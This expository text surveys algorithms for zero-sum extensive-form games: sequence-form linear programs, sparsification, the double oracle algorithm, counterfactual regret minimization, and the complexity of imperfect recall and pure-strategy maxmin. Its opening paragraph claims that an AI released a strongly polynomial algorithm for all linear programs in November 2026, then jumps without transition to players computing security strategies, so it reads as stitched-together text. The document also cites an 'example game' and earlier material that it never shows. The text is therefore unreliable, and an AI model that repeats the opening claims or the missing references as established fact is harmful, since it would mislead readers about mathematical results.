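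On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes it as deterministic and reports that the proof assistant Lean has checked key claims. If both players have perfect recall, either can now compute a security strategy in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in the number of points in the tree. This bound doesn't depend on the payoffs or chance probabilities, though each step takes longer when the numbers have more digits.

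The new bound concerns the worst case and does not shrink the payoff matrix. Practical solvers already work with a fixed number of digits, so the bound doesn't by itself make larger games solvable. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists another result released that day, a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Play in those games can return to an earlier position, so a finite tree does not generally describe them.

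### Short rules can produce enormous trees

If the running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, doubling the tree multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, such as eight when the time is proportional to the cube of the size. But the tree can be exponentially larger than a written description of the game's rules.

In the 1990s, Koller and Pfeffer built Gala to generate game trees from short descriptions of the rules. In one example, a version of tic-tac-toe, players choose each turn whether to write an x or an o, and the opponent sees only which square they used. The description takes about a dozen lines. If play always continued until the board was full, players could fill it in 9! × 2⁹ ways, or about 186 million.

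Even the number of moves available at random can make a program explode. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) studies games in which chance determines which of a player's n moves are available. The player needs a plan for each possible selection, so the sequence-form program has

```
2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1
```

variables. That is 13,313 for n = 11 and about 11.5 million for n = 20. The paper's own online learning algorithm is significantly faster on large games than the commercial solver Gurobi, even without counting the time needed to build the linear program.

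Simplified poker grows much more slowly. With n cards instead of three, its tree has 9n(n − 1) + 1 points and each player has 4n + 1 sequences. A 52-card deck gives 23,869 points and 209 sequences per player, whereas player 1 has 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴, merged pure strategies.

### From simplified poker to Rhode Island Hold'em

An early implementation of the method could already solve games of this size. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer used the solver CPLEX to compare the sequence form with the payoff table on simplified poker and an inspection game that models on-site checks under arms control treaties. They could not get results for their larger trees with the payoff table, but the sequence form let them solve trees of up to about 25,000 points.

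For the poker games, CPLEX solved even the largest program in less than 10 seconds, and generating the sequence form took most of the total time. The inspection games took much longer at similar sizes, so running time depends on more than the number of points in the tree.

The sequence form also helps outside linear programming. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) reports experiments on two families of random games. In one family, a method based on payoff tables failed on every game, while its sequence-form counterparts handled those games.

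Koller and Pfeffer expected to solve trees with hundreds of thousands of points soon, but thought full-scale poker was probably out of reach. They suggested grouping similar deals and solving the simplified game exactly. Billings and colleagues did this in 2003 for two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, replacing a game of about 10¹⁸ points with models of about 10⁷ points. The resulting strategies are optimal in the models but have no guarantee in the real game, because the models treat different hands as identical.

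Gilpin and Sandholm developed an algorithm that shrinks some games without changing their value. It merges situations that differ only in ways that do not affect play, such as a swap of two suits. They applied it to Rhode Island Hold'em, in which each player gets one private card and two shared cards follow. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and the original linear program would have had about 91 million rows. Merging reduced it to 1.2 million rows with about 50 million nonzero entries. CPLEX solved this program with an interior-point method in just under eight days, using 25 gigabytes of memory.

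### Making the payoff matrix sparser

The payoff matrix takes up most of the memory. It has at most one nonzero entry per leaf, but a game can have many more leaves than sequences. At the end of a Texas Hold'em hand, for instance, nearly every hand of player 1 can occur with nearly every hand of player 2. One endgame in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) has 96,922 sequences for both players together and 61 million nonzero payoff entries.

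These entries are highly repetitive. Suppose that each player holds one of 1,000 equally likely hands, ranked from weakest to strongest, and that xᵢ is player 1's weight for reaching a showdown with hand i. Against player 2's hand j, player 1 wins with the stronger hands and loses with the weaker ones, so player 1's payoff is proportional to

```
Tⱼ = (xⱼ₊₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀) − (x₁ + … + xⱼ₋₁)
```

Writing out all 1,000 totals takes 999,000 coefficients. But consecutive totals differ by only two terms:

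```
Tⱼ = Tⱼ₋₁ − xⱼ₋₁ − xⱼ
```

If the program includes the totals as extra variables, it needs only 4,996 coefficients to define them. Real poker also requires corrections for hands that share a card, since the players cannot both hold it, but these are comparatively few.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm looks for this kind of structure in any payoff matrix. It writes A as Â + UVᵀ, where Â, U and V together have far fewer nonzero entries than A. The program then computes w = Uᵀx once and uses Âᵀx + Vw in place of Aᵀx. For eight endgames from the 2017 match between Libratus and professional players, the factoring made the matrix 52 to 80 times smaller. In the endgame with 61 million entries, the simplex method's running time fell from 35 minutes to 3.5 minutes, plus 2.6 minutes for the factoring. Its memory use fell from 5.7 gigabytes to 269 megabytes. The algorithm finds nothing to compress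 in games whose payoff matrices are already sparse, such as Battleship.

Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, use the ranking of hands directly. Their better compression method subtracts neighboring rows, much like the running totals above, and reduces the number of entries by a factor of roughly 200 to 300 in less than a second. They tested the same eight endgames with many more bet sizes, using Gurobi on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

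| Endgame | Payoff entries | After compression | Time without compression | Time with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 6 | 60 million | 270,000 | 2.6 min | 7 s |
| River 8 | 96 million | 393,000 | Out of memory | 2.7 min |
| River 4 | 221 million | 776,000 | Not run | 17 min |
| River 3 | 476 million | 1.65 million | Not run | 3.3 h |

Gurobi found a corner solution in all eight endgames, and thus the exact value of each game, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm's algorithm for computing refined equilibria starts from such a solution. So far, poker games are the only games of practical interest known to have the structure this compression requires.

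### Growing a restricted game

The double oracle algorithm starts with a small part of the program and adds best responses as needed, instead of compressing the whole program. Bošanský and colleagues published a version for game trees in 2014 that builds the smaller, restricted game from sequences instead of whole pure strategies.

In the example game, suppose player 1 starts with only r, L and d, and player 2 with only p and t. The restricted game is worth 11. In the full game, player 1's best response to p and t is r, R and c, so the algorithm adds R and c. Player 1 then plays R and c for a payoff of 17, and the algorithm adds q and s from player 2's best response. The next restricted game is worth 13. Neither player can improve on that game's solution in the full game, so the algorithm stops without adding l.

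Adding sequences helps because player 1 can combine them. Once R and c are available, player 1 can also combine R with d or L with c. If the algorithm added whole pure strategies instead, it would have to add each combination separately.

This approach is exact if it runs until no best response improves the payoff. It works best if the players need only a small share of their sequences and the algorithm can compute best responses without storing the full payoff matrix. If an optimal plan needs most of the sequences, solving the full program directly would be faster, because the algorithm solves a series of growing programs and the last is nearly as large as the full one.

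### First-order methods

First-order methods keep a current plan for each player and repeatedly adjust it. They use the fact that Ay lists how much each of player 1's sequences contributes to the payoff against y, and Aᵀx does the same for player 2. A simple version takes a small step of size η in the better direction and then moves to the nearest valid plan:

```
x ← nearest plan to (x + η·Ay)
y ← nearest plan to (y − η·Aᵀx)
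```

If the players only react to each other in this way, their plans can circle around the solution. Averaging the plans over time or looking ahead before each step prevents this. Another remedy, smoothing, adds a small term to the payoff so that a player's best response changes gradually instead of jumping from one pure strategy to another.

These methods only multiply A by a plan and need no matrix factorization, and for many games a program can compute those products from the rules without storing A. However, they are slower to reach high accuracy. In the worst case, the best-known methods take a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the remaining gap, so each additional correct digit takes ten times as many rounds.

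The same idea has changed general linear programming. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a first-order solver that uses matrix products even to handle the constraints, so it runs well on graphics processors. The overview finds that PDLP can compete with established solvers, although researchers traditionally considered first-order methods too inaccurate for general use.

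### Counterfactual regret minimization

Game solvers more often use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A player's regret for a move at a given information set is how much more the player would have earned so far by always making that move there, with payoffs weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow play to reach that set. In each round, the player picks moves with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If no move has positive regret, all moves are equally likely.

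In the example game, both players begin by choosing every move with probability 1/2. Against player 2's starting strategy, L is worth 3 and R is worth 1, for an average of 2, so player 1 has a regret of 1 for L and −1 for R. Moves r and c also have positive regrets, so player 1 plays r, L and c in the second round. Player 2 plays q and s, based on its own regrets.

After each round, CFR averages the plans played so far. The last two columns give the bounds on the game's value that follow from these averages.

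| Round | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Value is at least | Value is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every move with probability 1/2 | Every move with probability 1/2 | 11.25 | 14 |
| 2 | r, L, c | q, s | 10.88 | 14.75 |
| 3 | r, L, and c with probability 1/16 | p with probability 7/8, s | 11.83 | 14.58 |

The bounds temporarily get worse in the second round. They eventually close in on 13 because regret controls the gap. Let R₁ be the amount by which player 1's best single plan in hindsight would have beaten the actual total payoff over T rounds, and let R₂ be the same amount for player 2. Adding R₁ and R₂ cancels the actual payoffs, since one player's gain is the other's loss. What remains is

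```
(R₁ + R₂)/T = (most that player 1 can get against average y)
              − (payoff that average x guarantees)
```

In CFR, total regret grows more slowly than T, so the gap shrinks to zero. The averages must use realization weights rather than move probabilities, for the reason given earlier in the example of the halfway point between two strategies.

CFR stores only a few numbers per sequence and can traverse the game tree without holding it in memory. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach error ε is proportional to 1/ε², so each additional digit of accuracy can take a hundred times as many rounds. In practice, newer variants that give later rounds more weight do much better than this bound, and Zhang and Sandholm note that these variants also outperform first-order methods with better theoretical guarantees.

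### When approximate methods win

Zhang and Sandholm compared Gurobi with the best of four CFR variants on a single processor core. They scaled the payoffs so that the largest was 1 and, for most games, ran CFR until the gap was at most 0.0001. For the Hold'em endgame, they used a looser target gap of about 0.007. They estimated CFR times longer than two hours by extrapolation.

| Game | Sequences | Payoff entries | Simplex | Interior-point | CFR |
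|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 cards | 12,014 | 95,056 | 2.4 s | 0.2 s | 30 min |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 42,478 | 11,136 | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 14 h |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 board | 3.2 million | 1.2 million | Over 30 min | 17 s | 24 h |
| Sheriff, a smuggling game | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.8 s | 3.5 min | 29 min |
| Hold'em endgame, compressed | 129,222 | 54 million | 4.9 min | Over 30 min | 3.3 h |

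Linear programming performs best in every row of the table, but whether the simplex or interior-point method is faster depends on the game. The simplex method solves Sheriff 74 times as fast as the interior-point method but doesn't finish Battleship within the time limit.

This CFR program was general and stored the whole payoff matrix. A version written for poker can use the ranking of hands to run each round about a thousand times faster. Zhang and Sandholm ran such a program on the endgame with 61 million payoff entries for about six minutes, the same total time as compression plus simplex. It reached a gap of 0.0003 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), while the simplex solution had a gap of less than 0.0000001. In an endgame that began one card earlier, however, the poker program reached a smaller gap than the interior-point method in the same time and used 133 megabytes of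 memory instead of 1.5 gigabytes, while the simplex method needed 54 minutes.

The difference matters little in poker. Farina and Sandholm consider a strategy good enough to play against top professionals if an opponent can gain at most 0.1 to 1 percent of the pot by exploiting its errors. With their compressed matrices, a CFR variant running on a laptop's graphics processor reached this standard within six seconds in every endgame, including those for which Gurobi needed hours. Solving the linear program is worth the extra time when the exact value or a corner solution is needed.

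Linear programs can't handle full-scale poker. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used a CFR variant to essentially solve two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the game that Koller and Pfeffer had thought too large. A perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand against their strategy.

Games with freely chosen bet sizes are larger still, so even one pass through the tree takes too long. Monte Carlo CFR samples parts of the tree in each round and estimates the regrets from them. Farina and colleagues explain that Libratus and its multiplayer successor Pluribus used this method to compute a rough strategy in advance, then recalculated smaller parts of the game during play using methods that searched those parts completely.

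Sampling makes the guarantee probabilistic, so the bound on regret can fail with some probability p. In the older analysis, the bound grew in proportion to √(1/p). Farina and colleagues reduced this factor to √(log(1/p)). For a failure probability of one in a million, that lowers the factor from 1,000 to about 3.7.

Faster hardware also favors CFR. Earlier programs for graphics processors had trouble matching the speed of well-optimized ones for ordinary processors. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from translating the game, before the first round, into a fixed series of operations that the graphics processor can replay without further instructions. This makes each round faster but doesn't change how many rounds CFR needs for another digit of accuracy.

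## What happens when a player forgets or may not randomize?

The methods so far assume that players remember their own moves and can randomize, but these assumptions don't always hold. Bridge partners can't show each other their cards, so game theorists treat them as one player who forgets at each turn what the other partner knew. Programmers who merge information sets to shrink a poker game can also create a player who forgets. An organization may need a fixed procedure that its staff can learn, which rules out randomizing.

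### Forgetting an earlier move

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets that choice, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper sees neither choice and dives left or right. The shooter gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise.

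The sequences L and R both lead into the shooter's second information set. Writing a separate plan equation for each gives

```
x(L) + x(R) = 1
x(LL) + x(LR) = x(L)
x(RL) + x(RR) = x(R)
```

The shooter's expected payoff is 4x(RR) − 1 if the goalkeeper dives left and 4x(LL) − 1 if the goalkeeper dives right. The linear program sets x(LL) = x(RR) = 1/2 and computes a guaranteed payoff of 1. But dividing the weights gives a probability of picking left at the second choice of 1 after L and 0 after R, which is contradictory because the shooter can't tell these cases apart.

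A behavior strategy picks left with probability a at the first choice and with a single probability b at the second. Then x(LL) = ab and x(RR) = (1 − a)(1 − b). Their product is a(1 − a)·b(1 − b), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller weight is at most 1/4. Therefore no behavior strategy guarantees more than 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0, and choosing each move with probability 1/2 guarantees 0.

With a mixed strategy, the shooter can toss a coin before the game to decide between "left both times" and "right both times". This guarantees 1, so mixed and behavior strategies have different security levels. Tewolde and colleagues do not consider mixed strategies because using a random draw made before the game to coordinate moves is itself a form of memory.

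### Forgetting whether a move took place

In the shoot-out, the linear program at least finds the best mixed strategy. It fails even at that in a game from von Stengel (2024), in *ADFOCS Exercises for Equilibrium Computation in Games*. Player 2 secretly picks one of three statements about two variables, g and h:

- g is false.
- g or h is true.
- h is false.

Player 1 then assigns truth values without knowing which statement player 2 picked, and gets 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If player 2 picked the first statement, player 1 assigns a value only to g, and if player 2 picked the third, only to h. If player 2 picked the second, player 1 assigns a value to g first, and to h only if g was set to false. When choosing a value for h, player 1 doesn't remember whether they already chose one for g.

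Let gT and gF be the moves that make g true and false, and hT and hF the corresponding moves for h. Player 1's payoffs against the three statements are

```
x(gF)        x(gT) + x(gF hT)        x(hF)
```

The plan equations allow x(gF) = x(gF hT) = x(hF) = 1, which would guarantee player 1 a payoff of 1. This plan sets h to true after the second statement and to false after the third, which no strategy of player 1 can do.

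Every pure strategy makes at least one statement false, so player 1 gets at most 2/3 if player 2 picks each statement with probability 1/3. Player 1 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing uniformly at random among the three assignments that make two statements true.

With a behavior strategy, let p be the probability of gF and q the probability of hF. The payoffs are p, 1 − pq and q. The best choice makes all three equal, so p = q and p = 1 − p². The solution is

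```
p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618
```

If p and q were both larger than this, 1 − pq would be smaller, so no behavior strategy guarantees more. This security level is irrational, although every payoff is 0 or 1. A linear program with rational coefficients and an optimal solution has a rational optimal value, so no such program has this security level as its optimal value. Koller and Megiddo published the first example of this kind in 1992.

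Players who forget whether they have already visited an information set are called absent-minded. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, give a one-player example in which the player moves left or right three times and can't tell which of the three moves is being made. The payoff is −2 for three lefts, −1 for three rights, and 0 otherwise. If the player goes left with probability p each time, the expected payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = √2 − 1. This behavior strategy does better than every mixed strategy, because a mixed strategy draws a pure strategy in advance, and a pure strategy repeats the same move at every visit, so the result is always three lefts or three rights.

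| Game | Value from the linear program | Best mixed strategy | Best behavior strategy | Best pure strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Three statements | 1 | 2/3 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Three identical choices | 0 | −1 | −0.343 | −1 |

### Why the problem is NP-hard

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and von Stengel built the game with three statements to illustrate their proof. The proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values to a list of variables makes every statement on a given list true. Each statement has the form "this variable is true, or that one is false, or …".

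Player 2 picks a statement, and player 1 then assigns values to the variables in it. Player 1 has one information set per variable, so player 1 must treat a variable the same way in every statement. If some assignment makes all the statements true, player 1 can follow it and always get 1. Otherwise, every pure strategy fails on at least one of the m statements, and player 2 can limit player 1's expected payoff to at most 1 − 1/m by picking a statement at random. Deciding whether player 1 can guarantee 1 is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

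This argument works for pure, mixed and behavior strategies. The tree stays small because 100 three-variable statements need at most 800 leaves. The proof would fail with perfect recall because player 1 could give the same variable different values depending on earlier moves.

### Which player forgets

If player 1 forgets, the linear program may report a higher guarantee than player 1 can achieve, as in the games above. If only player 2 forgets, player 1's plan is still valid, but the dual constraints let player 2 respond differently at points that player 2 can't tell apart. This overestimates player 2, so player 1 can rely on the reported guarantee but may be able to get more.

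The game with three statements shows this when the roles are reversed, so that player 1 picks the statement and gets 1 if it is false. The linear program returns 0, because a player 2 with perfect recall could make any statement true. But player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by picking each statement with probability 1/3. In the general version of this game, player 1 can guarantee a positive payoff exactly when no assignment makes all the statements true, so an opponent's forgetting can also make the problem as hard as satisfiability.

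If the opponent forgets but is not absent-minded, player 1 can return to the longer program, which has one inequality for each of the opponent's pure strategies. That program remains exact because such an opponent always has a pure best response, but the backward pass can no longer test its inequalities.

An opponent's forgetting does no harm if the opponent has A-loss recall, meaning that every loss of memory comes from forgetting which move the player made at an earlier information set. Mamoru Kaneko and Jeffrey Kline introduced this concept in 1995. The shooter has A-loss recall, but the player in the game with three statements does not, because that player forgets whether there was an earlier choice.

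A pure strategy specifies only one move at each information set, so a player with A-loss recall who follows one can work out the forgotten move from the strategy. Player 1 can therefore treat such an opponent as having perfect recall, and the compact linear program is exact again. The same reasoning explains why the program found the shooter's best mixed strategy. This reasoning doesn't apply to a player who makes a new random draw at each move.

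| Who forgets | Value from the linear program | Finding player 1's best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 2, with A-loss recall | Exact | Polynomial time |
| Only player 2, in other ways | Can be too low | Can be as hard as satisfiability |
| Only player 1, with A-loss recall | Exact for mixed strategies, can be too high for behavior strategies | Polynomial time for mixed strategies, NP-hard for behavior strategies |
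| Only player 1, in other ways | Can be too high for both | NP-hard for both |

### Adding products back to the program

Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, gave the first algorithm for approximating a forgetful player's best behavior strategy. It covers players who are not absent-minded. The program keeps the plan equations but adds a variable β(c) for the probability of each move c at a forgetful information set. For every sequence σ leading to that set, it requires

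```
x(σc) = x(σ)·β(c)
```

so the move has the same probability after each of these sequences. For the game with three statements, the new constraints include x(hT) = β(hT) and x(gF hT) = x(gF)·β(hT). The second one multiplies two unknowns, which makes the program bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either variable when the other is fixed.

The algorithm approximates each product by choosing the digits of β one at a time. If β(hT) is 0.36, for example, the product is 0.3·x(gF) + 0.06·x(gF), which is linear. Variables that must be 0 or 1 select the digits, and looser linear constraints cover the remainder. With P digits after the decimal point, the error is at most

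```
10^(−P) · (forgetful information sets on a path) · (moves per set) · (range of payoffs)/2
```

using the largest number of sets and moves in the game. For the three statements, this is 10^(−P) × 1 × 2 × 1/2, so three digits give an error of at most 0.001.

A branch-and-bound search avoids trying every combination of digits. It divides the possible probabilities into ranges and solves a linear program for each range to find an upper bound on the guarantee. It then turns each solution into a valid behavior strategy, whose payoff against a best response is a lower bound. The search drops ranges that can't beat the best strategy found so far and subdivides the others.

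The following calculation shows the idea with simple ranges instead of digits. Let b be the probability of hT. If b lies between two numbers, low and high, then

```
x(gF hT) ≤ high·x(gF)
x(gF hT) ≤ b − low·(1 − x(gF))
```

Both constraints are linear. Replacing the product with them gives these upper bounds:

| Range of b | Upper bound on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.571 |
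| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.636 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.5 |

The solution for the third range has x(gF) = 0.636 and b = 0.364. Played as a behavior strategy, it guarantees 0.595, which is more than any strategy in the first quarter or the last half of the interval can guarantee. The search can therefore drop those ranges and continue between 1/4 and 1/2, where the best guarantee must lie between 0.595 and 0.636.

Bošanský and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with six moves on each path, in which the opponent had A-loss recall and player 1 forgot in arbitrary ways. With three moves at each decision point, the branch-and-bound search took an average of 9.5 seconds, and a version that left the digit selection to a commercial solver took 158. With four moves, and about 5,000 points in the tree, the averages were 185 and 459 seconds. These averages exclude games that either method did not finish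 within two hours. The branch-and-bound search timed out on 17 games with three moves and 30 with four, out of more than 100 of each kind. In the 1990s, Koller and Pfeffer had solved larger poker trees with perfect recall in seconds.

Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Combining Incremental Strategy Generation and Branch and Bound Search*, start with a small part of the game tree and add moves as needed, as the double oracle algorithm does. This increased the size of games they could solve by at least an order of magnitude. They also solved a simplified, imperfect-recall version of a tic-tac-toe game with hidden moves faster than the original, which has perfect recall.

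Counterfactual regret minimization is not a safe substitute. Bošanský and colleagues describe a game with A-loss recall in which it can settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best guarantee. The game has two good pure strategies, but mixing them move by move produces very bad combinations.

### Games as polynomials

The expected payoff in a one-player game is a polynomial in the move probabilities, with one term per leaf. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove the converse, that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall. In that game, chance picks one of the polynomial's terms, and the player then makes one move for each variable in it. If a variable appears squared, the player visits its information set twice and is therefore absent-minded.

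Solving these games is therefore as hard as optimizing polynomials. For an absent-minded player, deciding whether a positive expected payoff is possible is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If the player is not absent-minded, the one-player problem is NP-complete. In that case, each probability appears only to the first power, so the player can shift it to 0 or 1 without lowering the expected payoff, and some pure strategy is optimal.

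Against an opponent, even a maximizer with A-loss recall may have to decide whether a sum of square roots is less than a given whole number. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this square-root-sum problem.

The search for harmless kinds of forgetting goes back to Yanovskaya's 1970 extension of Romanovskii's result. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan found a new class of easy games by reordering moves in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025). Suppose Alice and Bob play as a team. Alice sees something about a die roll and picks heads or tails, then Bob picks without seeing the roll or Alice's choice. Treated as a single player, the team forgets what Alice saw. If Bob moves first instead, the team forgets only Bob's choice and has A-loss recall. The payoff polynomial stays the same because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

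One can check in polynomial time whether this kind of reordering works. Gimbert and colleagues also prove that any game without absent-mindedness can be converted into an equivalent game with A-loss recall, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

### When no equilibrium exists

Forgetting can also make the most player 1 can guarantee lower than the least player 2 can hold player 1 to. In the shoot-out, the shooter can guarantee only 0 with a behavior strategy. The goalkeeper can't hold the shooter below 1, because the shooter can reply to any known strategy by choosing the less defended side both times. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavior strategies.

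Tewolde and colleagues classify how hard it is to find equilibria in games like this. Even distinguishing games that have an exact equilibrium from games that lack an approximate one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. They also study weaker equilibria in which each information set belongs to a separate "self" that takes the other selves' behavior as given. In one of their one-player examples, the payoff is 1 for choosing left twice, 2 for choosing right twice, and 0 for choosing one of each. Always choosing left satisfies the weaker condition despite the better alternative, because either self would reduce the payoff to 0 by switching alone.

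Finding such an equilibrium is easier than finding the best strategy. For one player, it takes polynomial time if the required accuracy is moderate and each information set has a limited number of moves. Von Stengel notes a related result from his 1997 paper with Koller, that if the opponent has perfect recall, a best behavior strategy for player 1 is always part of an equilibrium in which no separate self can gain by changing its moves.

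### Perfect recall without randomizing

Suppose that both players have perfect recall but player 1 must use a pure strategy. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) gives several reasons for this restriction. Pure strategies are easier to teach and verify, and randomizing may require an organization to buy the resources for several strategies when it will use only one.

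Every weight in the sequence-form program must now be 0 or 1. The dual constraints still give the correct guarantee for any given plan, but only the corners of the polytope are permissible plans. A point halfway between two corners is excluded, so this is no longer a linear program.

A player who may not randomize loses nothing against a known opponent strategy, because a linear payoff always has a maximum at a corner. But a guarantee is the smallest of several linear payoffs, and its maximum can lie between corners. In the example game, the security plan guarantees 13, while the best corner, (r, L, d), guarantees only 11. Duality also fails, because player 2's best pure strategy, (p, s), limits player 1 to 15, which is more than the 11 that player 1 can guarantee with a pure strategy.

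A solver can still use the linear program to rule out choices. The program gives an upper bound of 10⅓ if player 1 must pick c and 11⅓ if player 1 must pick d. Since (r, L, d) guarantees 11, player 1 can ignore c. In larger games, this search may have to examine exponentially many combinations.

### Why chance moves make the problem hard

Li and colleagues prove NP-hardness with the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the n numbers on a list add up to a target k. In their game, chance picks one of the numbers, and player 1 sees it and decides whether to include it. Player 2 then picks one of two payoff rules without seeing the number or the decision.

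| Player 1's decision for number j | Payoff under rule 1 | Payoff under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Include | n·j | 2k − n·j |
| Leave out | 0 | 2k |

If the included numbers add up to S, player 1's expected payoff is S under the first rule and 2k − S under the second. Player 1 can therefore guarantee k only by making S equal to k.

With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 10, no subset sums to 10, and the most player 1 can guarantee with a pure strategy is 9. Randomization makes the problem easy. Player 1 can always include 6 and include 3 and 5 with probability 1/2 each, so the sum S averages 6 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 10.

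Without chance moves, finding the best pure guarantee takes only linear time, as Hansen and colleagues prove. Once both players have fixed pure strategies, play follows a single path. Against a known pure strategy, player 2 can plan the whole path in advance and would gain nothing from seeing player 1's moves. The algorithm can therefore let player 2 see everything and work backward from the leaves:

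1. At each of player 2's decision points, take the smallest value among the moves.
2. At each of player 1's information sets, find the smallest value that each move could lead to from any point in the set, and select the move for which this value is largest.

The first branch of the example game has no chance moves. At {L, R}, L could lead to 10 or 20 and R to 15 or −5, so player 1 selects L, whose worst outcome is 10. The move l yields only 5, so player 1 starts with r for a guaranteed 10.

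With chance moves, player 2 may have to make a single choice that applies to several possible paths. In the subset-sum example, if player 2 saw everything, they could choose the rule that is worse for player 1 for each number separately and hold player 1 to 5⅓ instead of 9.

### Teams that may not randomize

Li and colleagues extend the classification to teams whose members each have perfect recall but can't share what they know. NP-complete problems are the hardest ones whose proposed solutions are easy to check.

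| Player 1 | No chance moves | Chance moves, player 2 sees everything | Chance moves, player 2 has perfect recall | Chance moves, player 2 is a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | Linear time | Linear time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Has perfect recall | Linear time | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a team | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

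Without chance moves, what player 2 knows makes no difference, but the problem is NP-complete if player 1 is a team. Li and colleagues illustrate the NP-complete case with the problem of coloring a map-like network with three colors so that directly connected points differ. The opponent shows each of two teammates one point, and each names a color without hearing the other's answer. The team wins if the teammates give the same color for the same point and different colors for directly connected points. The team has a pure strategy that always wins exactly when the network has a valid coloring.

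When the game has chance moves and the opponent is a team, even checking a proposed pure strategy is hard, because finding the team's best response is NP-hard. This remains true when player 1 sees every move and the team has only two members.
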